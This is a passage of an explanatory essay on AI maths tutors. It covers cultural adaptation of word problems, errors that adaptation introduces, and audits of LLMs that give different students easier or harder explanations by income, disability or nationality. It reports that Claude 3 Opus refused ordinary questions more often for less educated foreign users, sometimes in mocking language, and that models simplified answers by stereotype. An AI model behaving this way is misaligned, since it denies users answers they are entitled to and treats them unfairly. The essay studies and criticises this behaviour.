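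The researchers also asked GPT-5 specifically about students, which changed its estimates but barely improved them. Their correlation with real students' answers was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for its general estimates (1 would be a perfect match). The survey covered everyday norms, so it can't show whether models are wrong about how students learn mathematics. But it gives developers little reason to trust a model's description of a typical student from a particular country.

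A model can therefore exaggerate how alike people within a country are, or underestimate how much countries differ. Asking the student which settings are familiar avoids both mistakes, although a student who has been given the same kind of math problem for years may not know what else to ask for.

### Tutoring in a student's first language

Translation may matter more than a change of setting, because students can't learn much from an explanation they don't understand. An LLM can switch languages within a conversation, while few human tutors can teach in more than two or three. Suchdev and Lovato report that Khan Academy made Khanmigo free in Hindi for Indian teachers in 2024, and that India's national curriculum body has used AI to translate textbooks for the first two grades into 22 languages.

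A student's home language isn't always the best one for a tutor to use. A child who speaks Punjabi with her family but has always studied in English may never have heard the Punjabi word for "denominator", so she might want a story problem in Punjabi and the fractions in English. A student who has just moved from a Punjabi-language school to an English one may need the reverse at first.

To measure the benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign students to use the same tutor in different languages, then test them all in both languages. A test only in English or only in Punjabi would give students who had practised in that language an advantage unrelated to mathematics.

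Prompting in another language doesn't guarantee better cultural knowledge either. In the study of everyday norms, it sometimes led models to describe larger differences between societies, but these were closer to the survey results in only two of the four models.

### Errors that adaptation introduces

Suchdev and Lovato tested how LLMs adapt word problems to different countries. They took 60 problems from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems in English, and asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate and adapt each one. The prompt told the model to act as a teacher in India, Pakistan or Italy and named one of seven languages. The researchers recorded what happened to 6,489 names, foods, places and other details.

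The models often used the wrong currency for students in India learning in Bengali. In 77 of 101 cases they used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh, even though the prompt named India. For Hindi, they used rupees every time. Bengali is a major language in both India and Bangladesh, so the language seems to have overridden the country named in the prompt.

The Urdu and Sindhi versions of a problem about an Easter egg hunt replaced the hunt with an egg-searching competition at Eid, which isn't an Eid tradition. The arithmetic may be unaffected, but the student now has to make sense of a strange event, which adaptation is supposed to prevent.

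The models nearly always replaced names and currencies but kept "third-graders", although an Indian student would be in Standard 3 and an Italian one in *terza elementare*. Keeping the American grade name matters less than keeping the currency would, since most children could guess what a third-grader is.

Translation also reduced the variety of personal names. Suchdev and Lovato measured an average loss of 2.64 bits, which is like going from 60 equally common names to about 10. Variety in most other categories hardly changed. A child doing one worksheet wouldn't notice the loss, but a publisher adapting thousands of problems might portray India very repetitively.

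The three models made the same kind of change to a detail 62.5% of the time, but they also chose the same replacement only 33.5% of the time. Some disagreements are harmless, such as when one model picks the name Giulia and another picks Chiara. No students took part in the study, and neither person who coded the changes knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, though they consulted colleagues about difficult cases. The results are therefore better evidence about obvious errors than about what students would find natural.

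Adaptation can also introduce faults into maths problems. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems*, Ikram, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rewrite 600 problems using 20 interests as themes. GPT-5.2 then ran separate checks for unsolvable problems, unrealistic details, difficult language and settings that children wouldn't relate to. The checks found few unsolvable problems. The most common faults were unrelatable settings and unrealistic details, such as a basketball court whose centre circle had a radius of seven inches.

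Ikram and colleagues then had the model revise the problems that failed. One revision removed most of these faults, but in at least one case the repair did more harm than the original fault. One version of the system turned (−7) × (−1.1), with the rock band Led Zeppelin as the topic, into a problem about a fan buying seven stickers at $1.10 each. The new problem is much more realistic and the answer is still 7.7, but the student no longer practises multiplying negative numbers. Checking only the answer would miss this.

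In the study with eight teachers, GPT-4o turned a problem about circles into one about proportions with no circles in it, and a teacher had to ask the model to restore them. Cultural adaptation could easily remove the maths being practised in the same way, for example if a model replaced a problem about converting miles to kilometres with one that used only kilometres.

It is also hard to check whether a problem's setting suits a student. Three adults judged 45 of the rewritten problems for Ikram and colleagues, and they agreed on whether the settings were relatable barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.02). They agreed more about realism (0.31). A developer could probably automate some checks for odd quantities, but only the student can say whether a setting is familiar.

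### Whether models solve adapted problems as well

A tutor also has to correctly solve the problems it adapts. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) tested models on six regional versions of GSM8K with the same underlying mathematics. Even the larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did noticeably worse on these than on the original. Mistral Saba, which had more training on local data from some of the regions, did better on the versions for those regions.

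*Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) describes a similar test with versions for India, China, Korea, Japan and Africa. Suchdev and Lovato report that models generally did best on the American originals. One possible reason is that the models had seen the originals, or very similar problems, during training. If so, the lower scores on the other versions would partly show that the original scores were too high.

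*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that models answered factual questions less accurately when the prompt used a measurement system other than their default. Reasoning step by step helped but took more computation, so people who use those measurement systems would wait longer or pay more for the same answer.

All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and leading models have become much better at mathematics since then. A newer test suggests that the names in a problem now have little effect on most models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares logic questions about people with names from seven nationalities to the same questions about X and Y. In 23 of 29 models, the largest difference for any nationality was at most 4.7 percentage points.

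The clear exception was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 13 to 34 points lower when questions used names instead of letters. Most of the variation between nationalities came from refusals. The model refused 46% of questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. Accuracy on the questions it answered varied by only about six points. A developer who chose a small model to save money could therefore introduce a problem that the larger models don't have.

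### When the user states a nationality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT studied the effect of describing the person asking, which is different from changing a name in a problem. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The user biographies they added, which sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's score, varied the user's education, English proficiency or country.

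The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly in the main country comparisons. Each figure averages the results for a male and a female version of the biography.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 89 | 96 |
| Highly educated American | 96 | 90 | 95 |
| Highly educated Iranian | 96 | 90 | 92 |
| Highly educated Chinese | 96 | 91 | 96 |
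| Less educated American | 94 | 75 | 92 |
| Less educated Iranian | 93 | 76 | 80 |
| Less educated Chinese | 94 | 74 | 84 |

The user's country made almost no difference for GPT-4 and Llama 3. Llama 3 was much less accurate with less educated users, but the drop was about the same for all three countries. Only Claude 3 Opus's results differed greatly by nationality, mainly when the biography also described little education.

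On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse when the biography described a non-native English speaker. For highly educated users, Claude 3 Opus scored 72% to 76% when they were Iranian, 79% to 81% when they were American and 81% to 82% when they were Chinese, so being foreign was evidently not enough to lower its score.

Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a biography. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of the time in every condition. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those that Claude 3 Opus gave to less educated users, including some that imitated broken English.

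Many of the refusals concerned sensitive subjects. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* describes a question about nuclear bombs that Claude 3 Opus wouldn't answer for a less educated Russian but answered correctly for a highly educated user. Such topics would rarely come up in fractions tutoring. Other refusals are more worrying for tutoring. In these, the model responded that it couldn't answer confidently given the user's background, although it answered the same question correctly for others.

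Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that training on human ratings might cause this by rewarding models for withholding information that could mislead someone.

The results for nationality are hard to interpret because the biographies also differed in other ways. GPT-4 wrote the less educated foreign biographies with instructions to imitate how the person would realistically speak English, so the models may have reacted to the way the English was written as much as to the country.

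The exact wording of the biography also made a big difference to the scores. Llama 3 got 67% of the science questions right with one biography of a highly educated American, but 89% and 90% with two others. Claude 3 Opus scored 80% for less educated Iranians in the table, but 69% with another biography of a less educated Iranian. Results from a single biography are therefore weak evidence for any claim about a nationality.

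All three models date from early 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The questions were multiple-choice and covered science and general knowledge, so the experiment didn't test whether a model explains mathematics differently.

Haq and Saldías (2026) followed it up in *Dialect vs Demographics* by testing two newer open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. In some prompts, they stated that the user was Black, white or Singaporean. In others, they gave no identity but used African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. The models had to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender.

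Stating an identity led to more refusals for Black users, while writing in dialect cut refusals almost to zero. The answers to dialect prompts were also slightly closer to the reference text from Wikipedia, though more negative in tone. These results suggest that non-standard English doesn't always get worse answers. Haq and Saldías used one fixed dialect instruction for each group, refined with an LLM's help, so real speakers might get different results. Their test also used different models, questions and identities from the MIT one, so it can't show whether newer models have stopped giving Iranian users less accurate answers.

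## When treating students differently is unfair

A tutor that adapts to its students treats them differently on purpose. Some differences help, such as giving a novice a worked example. Others are plainly unfair, such as answering a science question incorrectly because the user is Iranian. Many cases fall in between, and people who disagree about them are often using different standards of fairness.

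### Three standards of fairness

The simplest standard is to give every student the same treatment, with the same explanations, problems and time. Treatment according to need means teaching each student in a way that suits what they currently know. Equal chances of learning means that every student should be about as likely as any other to reach a given goal, even if some need much more help.

Suppose Amy and Ben share an hour with a human tutor to learn to add fractions with different denominators. Amy can already add fractions with the same denominator and needs 10 more minutes. Ben is unsure what a denominator is and needs 50.

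| Standard | Amy's lesson | Ben's lesson | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same treatment | 30 minutes on different denominators | The same 30 minutes | Amy learns the skill and is bored for 20 minutes, while Ben follows very little |
| According to need | 30 minutes, moving on to mixed numbers | 30 minutes, starting with what a denominator is | Both learn a lot, but Amy gets further ahead and Ben doesn't reach the goal |
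| Equal chances | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | Both reach the goal, but Amy learns nothing else |

No division of the hour meets all three standards. An LLM tutor eases the conflict because it can teach both students at once for as long as each needs. But Ben still has to find 40 more minutes than Amy, probably from another subject or his free time.

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) applies the same-treatment standard to groups, defining bias as treating students differently because of protected characteristics, such as sex, income or disability. By this definition, a tutor is biased if it gives girls and boys different lessons because of their sex, but not if it gives Amy and Ben different lessons because they know different things.

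The definition works well in an experiment where the model receives only a label, because nothing else could justify a difference. It is harder to apply to records of real lessons. If the boys in a school have studied fractions and the girls haven't, a tutor that adapts perfectly to demonstrated knowledge will give the girls easier problems on average, so a gap between groups in records of real lessons could come from bias or from good teaching.

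### Stereotype bias and reverse bias

Weissburg and colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias and found both in the same model. Stereotype bias follows a common stereotype, for example when a tutor chooses easier explanations for girls than for boys. Reverse bias goes against one, for example when a tutor chooses harder explanations for physically disabled students than for able-bodied students.

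Reverse bias can harm students too, because they learn best from material at the right level. A girl who can already add fractions wastes time on steps she doesn't need, and may conclude that the tutor thinks she is weak. A disabled student who is new to fractions gets an explanation that skips steps, and may blame himself for not following it. In the meta-analysis of expertise reversal, giving novices too little support and giving advanced students too much were roughly equally harmful.

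The two biases also don't cancel out. If a tutor made explanations too easy for half of the girls in a class and too hard for the other half, the average level for girls could match the average for boys, even though every girl would be getting explanations at the wrong level.

### The case for using group information

A developer might still want to use group labels as a starting point. The best argument for this has three premises:

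1. Some groups of students know more mathematics than others on average.
2. A tutor that has these averages makes better first guesses about new students, which saves time.
3. If the guess about a student is wrong, the student's answers soon correct it.

The conclusion is that a tutor should rely on the group average until it has better information. Economists call this statistical discrimination, treating people according to their group's average because information about them as individuals is missing. It doesn't require hostility towards the group, and the averages may be accurate.

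Group averages often differ, but students within a group usually differ much more. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the averages are 0.3 SD apart. A randomly chosen student from the lower-scoring group will outscore a randomly chosen student from the other group about 42% of the time. An LLM may also have the averages wrong, as models did when they estimated social norms in different countries.

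Someone defending the first premise could cite *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007), which reports that when teachers perceive a difference between demographic groups, the difference usually exists. But teachers base their expectations mainly on students' earlier grades and achievement. Once researchers account for achievement, a student's background usually has little or no effect on what the teacher expects. The main exception is that teachers assume girls try harder than boys, though there is little evidence that they do.

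In experiments, teachers show more bias when they have little or ambiguous information about a student, often expecting more from one group than from another. An AI tutor given only a label for a student, such as nationality, also has little information about them.

A better first guess saves little time. Suppose 40% of students in one group can add fractions and 60% in another group of the same size can. A tutor that doesn't know which group a new student belongs to will be right half the time when it guesses whether they can add fractions. If it knows the group, it can guess "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, and be right 60% of the time.

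Asking one question works much better. With the slip rate of 0.1 and guess rate of 0.2 used earlier, the answer leads to the right verdict for 85% of students. The label then makes no difference to the verdict, because the estimated probability that a student knows the skill is above 0.5 after a right answer and below 0.5 after a wrong one, whichever group the student is in. So using the label saves at most one question, and answering that question is useful practice anyway.

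Testing a student on 200 skills, with a one-minute question for each, would take over three hours. A reasonable starting estimate could shorten this a lot, and a student's earlier marks or answers on related skills give a better one than nationality or sex. The case for using nationality or sex is strongest when a student has no record and asks a single question, because the tutor has no time to learn anything else. Even then, the year group is a better guide, since it at least indicates what the student's class is studying.

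### How quickly answers correct a first guess

A simple calculation supports the third premise. Sam and Alex come from the two groups, so a tutor starts with an estimate of 0.4 for Sam and 0.6 for Alex. Both then answer correctly. The table shows the results of the knowledge-tracing formula without the learning step.

| Right answers so far | Sam | Alex | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
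| One | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Two | 0.931 | 0.968 | 0.037 |
| Three | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.009 |

After three right answers, the label makes almost no difference, but it can still delay Sam. If the tutor counts 0.95 as mastery, Alex can move on after two right answers, while Sam needs a third for the same work. Among students who have the skill, 81% of Alex's group would get their first two problems right and move on, while only 73% of Sam's group would get the first three right.

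This happens even though the group averages are accurate. It is clearly unfair under the same-treatment standard, because equal work gets unequal results. Someone who cares most about need could accept it, since the tutor has slightly weaker evidence that Sam has the skill. One extra problem is only a little more work, but the students who have to do it are the ones who know more than the label suggests.

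The calculation also assumes the problems are hard enough to separate students who have the skill from those who don't. Each right answer multiplies the odds that a student has the skill, p/(1 − p), by the probability that a student with the skill answers correctly divided by the probability that a student without it does. For Sam and Alex, this ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

Now suppose the tutor sets problems so easy that 98% of students with the skill and 95% of students without it solve them. Each right answer then multiplies the odds that the student has the skill by only 1.03. Ten right answers in a row would raise Sam's estimate from 0.40 to 0.48 and Alex's from 0.60 to 0.67, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

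The difference matters most when the estimate decides which problems a student gets. If the tutor sets hard problems only above 0.5, Alex gets one immediately and reaches 0.87 by solving it. Sam has to solve 14 easy problems in a row first. One careless mistake would cancel out about 29 right answers, because a mistake on such an easy problem is much stronger evidence than a right answer.

Sam is even worse off if the program tracks each skill separately. Adding fractions with the same denominator would then count as a different skill, so the program's estimate of Sam's skill with different denominators would stay at 0.40 however many easy problems Sam solved.

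The mistake about Sam could last for weeks, but the tutor corrects a first guess that is too high much faster. If Alex can't add fractions after all, Alex will probably get the first hard problem wrong, which lowers the estimate from 0.60 to 0.16. Alex may find this discouraging, but the mistake lasts for only one problem.

It could also spread to later students, whose starting estimates usually come from earlier students' results. If the tutor gives Sam's group fewer hard problems this year, the group will probably learn less. Its average would then be low partly because of the tutor, and next year's students from that group would start with an even lower estimate.

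### A label whose effect grew

Evidence from American schools also casts doubt on the third premise. Schools there classify some children as English learners, which entitles them to language support. The tests and cut-offs vary by state and district, so two children with the same English and academic skills may be classified differently.

Umansky and Dumont's *English Learner Labeling* used national data to compare similar children with and without the English learner label. According to Brookings' *Do teachers have biased academic perceptions of their English learner students?*, teachers had a lower opinion of labelled children's academic skills, including in mathematics. The effect was modest in kindergarten but grew to about a quarter of a standard deviation by second grade. The effect should have shrunk if teachers had been correcting a wrong first guess.

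Teachers may have kept misjudging the children. Or the children may have fallen behind by second grade because schools often put English learners in lower-level classes, and the teachers' opinions would then have become accurate. The second explanation would not support the argument either, because the label would have helped cause the difference it was supposed to predict.

The comparison wasn't randomised, so the result depends on the children having been as similar at the start as they appeared. The label had no such effect in bilingual classrooms. Brookings suggests that teachers there may be better able to judge what the children know.

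### Whether low expectations reduce learning

All this matters less if low expectations do students little harm. Psychologists have studied the effects of human teachers' expectations on students for more than half a century.

Jussim separates two effects of a wrong expectation. A teacher who underestimates a student may mark the same work more harshly, which changes the grade but not what the student learns. Or the teacher may treat the student differently, so that the student learns less and the expectation comes true. Psychologists call the second effect a self-fulfilling prophecy.

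The best-known experiment is *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson. At an elementary school where most children were poor, they gave every child an ordinary IQ test with an impressive false name. They then picked a fifth of the children at random and told teachers that the test had identified them as the most likely to make dramatic progress that year. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained nearly 4 IQ points more than the others, according to *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984).

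Some of the scores are hard to believe. Jussim lists five chosen children with very large changes, including one who went from 17 to 110 and another who went from 133 to 202. Without those five, the difference between the groups disappears. Most of the effect came from the first two grades, where a child's score on a written test depends heavily on willingness to try.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own, and it tested only high expectations. Deliberately lowering teachers' opinions of children would be hard to justify, so direct evidence about low expectations is scarcer. Jussim interprets the research as showing that high expectations are more likely to help students than low ones are to harm them.

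Raudenbush combined 18 experiments of this type and found an average effect on IQ of only 0.11 SD. The average conceals a striking pattern:

| How long teachers had known the class before the false prediction | Experiments | Average effect on IQ (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| No time | 4 | 0.32 |
| One week | 3 | 0.26 |
| Two weeks | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than two weeks | 8 | −0.04 |

Teachers who already knew their students seem to have ignored the prediction. In one experiment, 61% of teachers said afterwards that they hadn't expected the children to improve as predicted. This supports the idea that what students have shown they know can override a false label.

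But the order of the information matters. In the experiments where teachers had no earlier contact with the children, the false information came first and still had an effect at the end, even though teachers had plenty of time to see how the children really performed. Raudenbush suggests that an early prediction may affect how teachers interpret what they see in the first days or weeks. A tutor that receives a learner profile before a student's first answer is in a similar position.

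The evidence for this pattern has two weaknesses. Only seven experiments had a week or less of contact, and the researchers who kept contact low often made their false predictions more convincing in other ways too. In one experiment, the principal met teachers individually to stress how important the IQ results were.

Teachers' expectations may affect students' achievement more than they affect students' IQ. Raudenbush cites a 1980 review by Smith that found an average effect of 0.38 SD on achievement and 0.16 SD on IQ.

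Other researchers have recorded the expectations that teachers form early in the year without being misled, then tested whether these predict later achievement among students with similar earlier results and backgrounds. Jussim puts the typical effect at 0.1 to 0.2, and *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005) gives the same range. So if a teacher expects 1 SD more from one of two otherwise similar students, that student typically ends the year 0.1 to 0.2 SD ahead.

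This effect is small, but close to the gain from adaptive practice in Taipei. The estimate may be too high, because a teacher might notice something that isn't in the student's record, such as a new determination to work. Jussim attributes about two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and achievement to teachers being right about their students, and the rest to self-fulfilling prophecies.

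The effects seem to be larger for some of the students a tutor is most likely to stereotype. According to Jussim, some of the largest recorded effects were among African American students, students from poorer families and students with a history of low achievement. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, an encyclopedia entry, also lists girls in mathematics classes.

Published results may exaggerate the effects, since small studies are more likely to be published if they find large effects. Jussim makes this point in a book chapter also called *Teacher Expectations*. In another chapter, *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, Jussim concludes that the effect on IQ is zero or very small.

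Jussim takes a strong position in this debate, arguing in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* that even stereotypes are more accurate than psychologists usually admit. But Raudenbush, working separately, also found that teachers' expectations have a small effect on average.

The finding that teachers' false expectations can change students' results has replicated. Only about a third of the early studies found this effect, but chance alone would produce a positive result in about 5%. A 1978 analysis of 345 studies by Rosenthal and Donald Rubin left little doubt that the effect exists. The more famous claim, that a teacher's belief can greatly raise a child's IQ, has not held up.

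### Ability groups

Schools act on their expectations when they divide students into ability groups. Grouping can help when it matches teaching to what children know, as it did in some of the Teaching at the Right Level trials. It can also hold back a child placed in a low group by mistake, because the child rarely gets work that would reveal the error. The encyclopedia entry lists students in low-ability groups among those most affected by self-fulfilling prophecies.

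One of the studies in Raudenbush's analysis tested a deliberate misplacement. In 1966, Flowers paired seventh-grade groups with similar test scores and placed one group from each pair at a moderately higher level for a year. The higher-placed groups ended up 0.18 SD ahead in IQ, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gain was about 5 points in one school, with no apparent gain in the other. Flowers also used existing groups instead of assigning students at random, so the study is only weak evidence that a higher placement helps.

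Whether grouping is unfair probably depends largely on how easily a student can leave a group. Teaching at the Right Level retests students regularly, which should keep a wrong placement from lasting long. An AI tutor could repeat the mistake of a fixed low group by keeping a student on easy problems.

### Too much praise and too little criticism

Low expectations can look like kindness. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) cites research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, tend to give minority students too much praise and too little useful criticism, partly because they fear seeming racist. Tan and colleagues found similar patterns in LLMs' feedback on essays.

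Suppose two students both add 1/4 and 1/3 and get 2/7. The tutor tells one that the denominators have to match, but only praises the other's effort. The second student may feel better, but still can't add fractions and can't correct a mistake nobody has pointed out. The research Tan and colleagues cite is about the feedback teachers give, so it doesn't show how much learning students lose.

Comforting a student can have a similar problem. *It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math* (Rattan, Good and Dweck, 2012) reports four small studies of how people respond to a student who does badly on a first test. In one, 95 undergraduates each read an article claiming either that mathematical intelligence is mostly fixed or that people can mostly develop it. They then imagined teaching a 12- or 13-year-old who had scored 65%.

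Participants who had read that intelligence is fixed blamed 42% of the student's result on a lack of mathematical intelligence, while the other group blamed 26% on it. They were also more willing to console the student and to set less homework. Whether the student was named Jennifer or Jason made no difference.

In another of the studies, 54 students imagined getting 65% on a calculus test and then hearing from their professor. The professor told every student that they were talented in general and expressed care for them. One group heard only this. The professor also comforted a second group, for example by saying that not everyone is a "math person" and promising easier tasks. The professor advised a third group to change how they studied and promised them harder tasks.

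Students who got comfort rated their motivation at 3.3 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those who got only the kind words and 5.3 for those who got advice. The students who got comfort expected a final grade of about 71%, while those who got advice expected about 81%.

*Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck* (Bonilla, 2025) repeated this experiment with 54 Stanford undergraduates. Motivation was again much lower after comfort (3.0) than after kind words alone (5.3) or advice (5.5).

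The two experiments had similar results, but both asked students at selective universities to imagine a conversation, and neither measured learning. The comforting response also combined several things, including easier tasks and a remark about "math people", so the tasks might have been as discouraging as the remark. Kind words alone did much less harm, which suggests that a tutor can be sympathetic without lowering its demands.

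Comfort may be most common for the pupils it could harm most. Tes reports a survey that found it more common among teachers of lower-attaining pupils, and most common for children with special educational needs.

### Whether the findings apply to software

All the research on expectations described here concerns human teachers, and the effects may be larger or smaller with software. Jussim describes two ways a teacher's expectations can affect learning. When teachers expect a lot from students, they give them more chances to master difficult material. They are also warmer towards those students, which can increase motivation.

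An AI tutor that sets easier problems because of a label takes away the same chances to learn as a teacher who does so, so this part of the research probably applies to AI tutors. The effect on motivation is harder to predict. Students may care less about a program's assessment of them than about a teacher's, or they may trust it more because it seems objective.

A developer could test whether expectations affect learning by adapting the 1968 experiment. In a tutor like Eedi's, software could add ten points to the predicted scores of a randomly chosen half of the students and change nothing else. If expectations matter, those students should learn more, but they might learn less because some would get explanations that are too advanced. The experiment would not deliberately lower anyone's score.

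### Disability, language support and requests for easier work

Students who tell an AI tutor about a disability usually want the tutor to change how it teaches. A blind student can't use a picture of a pizza cut into slices, so giving every student the same picture would be unfair. A student with dyslexia may want the tutor to read problems aloud. Neither disability is a reason to give the student easier fractions, and a tutor that does so is treating the disability as evidence that the student knows less math.

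Dyscalculia, a specific difficulty with numbers, is a harder case because the diagnosis does concern mathematics. A tutor could sensibly offer a number line or more written steps from the start. But it can't tell from the diagnosis which skills the student has, so it should still set some problems at the normal level.

Jussim warns that diagnoses strongly affect what teachers expect and often contribute to negative self-fulfilling prophecies. Many students also have the wrong diagnosis. A tutor that ignored all diagnoses would avoid these errors, but it would deny students help they had asked for.

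*Bulwark or Barrier?* (2025), a study of Texas high schools, notes that the English-learner label can also give students important support while limiting their access to other opportunities.

Losing English-learner status too early can harm students. California made the status harder to leave after teachers and administrators worried that some students were struggling without support. *The Effects of Changing Test-Based Policies for Reclassifying English Learners* reports that, among Latino students in Los Angeles, leaving the status under the old rules had harmed those in high school. The stricter rules improved the effect of leaving by 0.18 standard deviations on later English results and by 11 percentage points on graduation.

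These results are about English and graduation, so they support help with language but give a tutor no reason to set easier mathematics.

A request for an easier explanation is different because it comes from the student and concerns the lesson in progress. Refusing it would be patronising, and the explanation may have been bad. But the student may also ask because they are tired, lack confidence or want to finish quickly, so the request is weak evidence that they lack the skill.

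The tutor can help and then return to the problem it had planned, as it can with a student who says "I'm bad at maths". If it sets easier problems from then on, the student could get stuck as Sam did.

A tutor could treat a group of students unfairly even if it has no information about who belongs to that group. Suppose girls ask for easier explanations more often than boys who know just as much. A tutor that made the problems easier after every such request would give girls easier mathematics. Girls would then have a worse chance of learning, even though the tutor treated every request identically. Changing the explanation but keeping the same problem would remove most of the difference.

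## Tests of whether tutors teach identical students differently

Audits that change only the student's description are the most direct test of whether a tutor relies on assumed ability. If a model consistently writes easier explanations for "a low-income student" than for "a high-income student", the label must be causing the difference.

### How an audit works

Weissburg and colleagues gave models two tasks. In the choosing task, the model picks the best explanation of a topic for a particular student from several that differ in difficulty and appear in random order. In the writing task, it writes its own explanation for that student.

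The measure for the choosing task is the mean choice value, which is the average level the model picks across all topics. The measure for the writing task is the mean grade level, which is the average of three readability formulas that all use sentence length: Flesch–Kincaid, one that also counts words of three or more syllables, and one that also counts letters.

Suppose a model chooses among five levels for four topics:

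| Label | Levels chosen | Mean choice value | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 2.5 | −1.225 |
| Middle-income | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| High-income | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.5 | +1.225 |

To normalise the scores, the researchers subtract the average of the three values (3.0) from each value and divide by their standard deviation (0.41). The mean absolute bias is the average of the normalised scores, ignoring minus signs, which is 0.82 here. The maximum difference bias is the gap between the highest and lowest normalised scores, which is 2.45 here.

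Normalising makes different tasks easier to compare, but it hides how big the differences are. Mean choice values of 2.99, 3.00 and 3.01 would produce the same two bias scores as the values in the table, although no student would notice differences that small.

Weissburg and colleagues tested 27 labels covering race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. They used nine models and more than 17,000 explanations, including news articles written at three levels for people learning English. They ran every test on only three of the models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024.

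### Income and disability

The largest differences were between income labels and between disability labels. In the writing task, all three main models followed the stereotypes for both income and disability. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with an example about swapping apples for oranges, and to a high-income student with one about international business.

The results of the choosing task were more confusing. Gemini's and Llama's choices mostly went against stereotypes. GPT-4o wrote simpler explanations for disabled students but chose harder ones for them.

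Weissburg and colleagues also included the labels "beginner", "average" and "expert" as a check, and the results help explain the confusion. In the writing task, the text got harder in that order, as it should. But in the choosing task, many models picked an easier explanation than expected for the expert. When the researchers asked GPT-4o why, it answered that advanced students are best suited to high-level explanations, perhaps meaning broad overviews.

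In the choosing task, high-income students also got easier explanations than expected. The income labels followed the same pattern as the beginner and expert labels in nearly all the experiments, so a model that picked an easy text for a high-income student may have been treating the student as an expert. If so, some of the apparent reverse bias was the usual stereotype, and the writing task is a better guide to bias than the choosing task.

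Gupta and colleagues repeated both tasks with fuller profiles that combined income and disability with details such as caste, race and type of college. They tested 100 Indian and 100 American profiles on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, using competition mathematics and problems from India's engineering entrance exam. All four models gave high-income students more complex explanations than low-income students, with effect sizes of 0.21 to 0.81 SD. The SD is the spread of the explanations' scores, so these figures aren't comparable with effects on exam results.

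Some of these gaps are small when measured in school grades. The 0.21 SD effect came from GPT-4o-mini, whose explanations of the entrance-exam problems averaged grade 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones. By comparison, changing the label from "child" to "teen" in Weissburg's writing task raised the level from about grade 7 to grade 10. GPT-OSS-20B hardly showed the income effect on the entrance-exam problems, where every income group's average was within 0.05 grades of the overall average, although Gupta and colleagues describe the effect as universal.

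Disability had a similar effect in most of the tests. GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 10.6 for disabled American students and 11.3 for others. GPT-OSS-20B instead wrote more complex explanations for disabled students.

The study found a gap of 2.55 grades between explanations for the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles. Few pairs of students would get such different explanations, because these profiles are extremes. The gap was smaller, at 1.15 grades, between high-income students at an Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), one of India's most selective colleges, and low-income students at a state college.

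Gupta and colleagues argue that two labels together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The 1.15-grade gap gives this some support, since a rough calculation suggests that the separate effects of income and college add up to about 0.8 grades. But probably only about ten of the 100 profiles had each combination, and those profiles also differed in other ways.

### National origin and language of instruction

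Results were least consistent for national origin. In the writing task, all three main models Weissburg tested followed stereotypes about national origin. In the choosing task, the differences between national origins were sometimes too small to be significant by the researchers' usual standard.

The models may still have taken national origin into account when choosing. Before normalisation, the average for this set of labels was often the lowest of any set, which suggests that students got easier explanations whenever the prompt mentioned where they came from. Normalising removes this difference, so a model that gave every foreign student the same very easy text would score zero on both bias measures. Weissburg and colleagues point out that their list had no privileged label, such as "citizen", to compare with the others.

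All the models also often replied in Spanish to a student labelled Hispanic, although the prompt was in English. Replying in a student's own language can help, but many Hispanic students in the United States learn maths in English and some don't speak Spanish, so the label isn't enough to determine which language to use.

For Indian students, Gupta and colleagues varied the language of the student's schooling. Three of the four models wrote simpler explanations for students educated in Hindi or a regional language than for those educated in English. The effects, 0.14 to 0.26 SD, were smaller than many of the income effects. The claim that language matters most comes from the extremes of complexity. On the competition mathematics, the most complex tenth of explanations all went to English-educated students.

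The two results are hard to reconcile. About 37% of the Indian profiles had a Hindi or regional-language education. If scores followed a bell curve, then with an average effect of 0.26 SD, those students would still receive roughly a quarter of the most complex explanations. Language clearly had some effect, but whether it ranks first depends on the measure.

Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English might help a student who finds English difficult, but argue that the model had no evidence of how well any of the students knew English and inferred their ability from the label. A student who has reached an IIT after school in Hindi may read English well.

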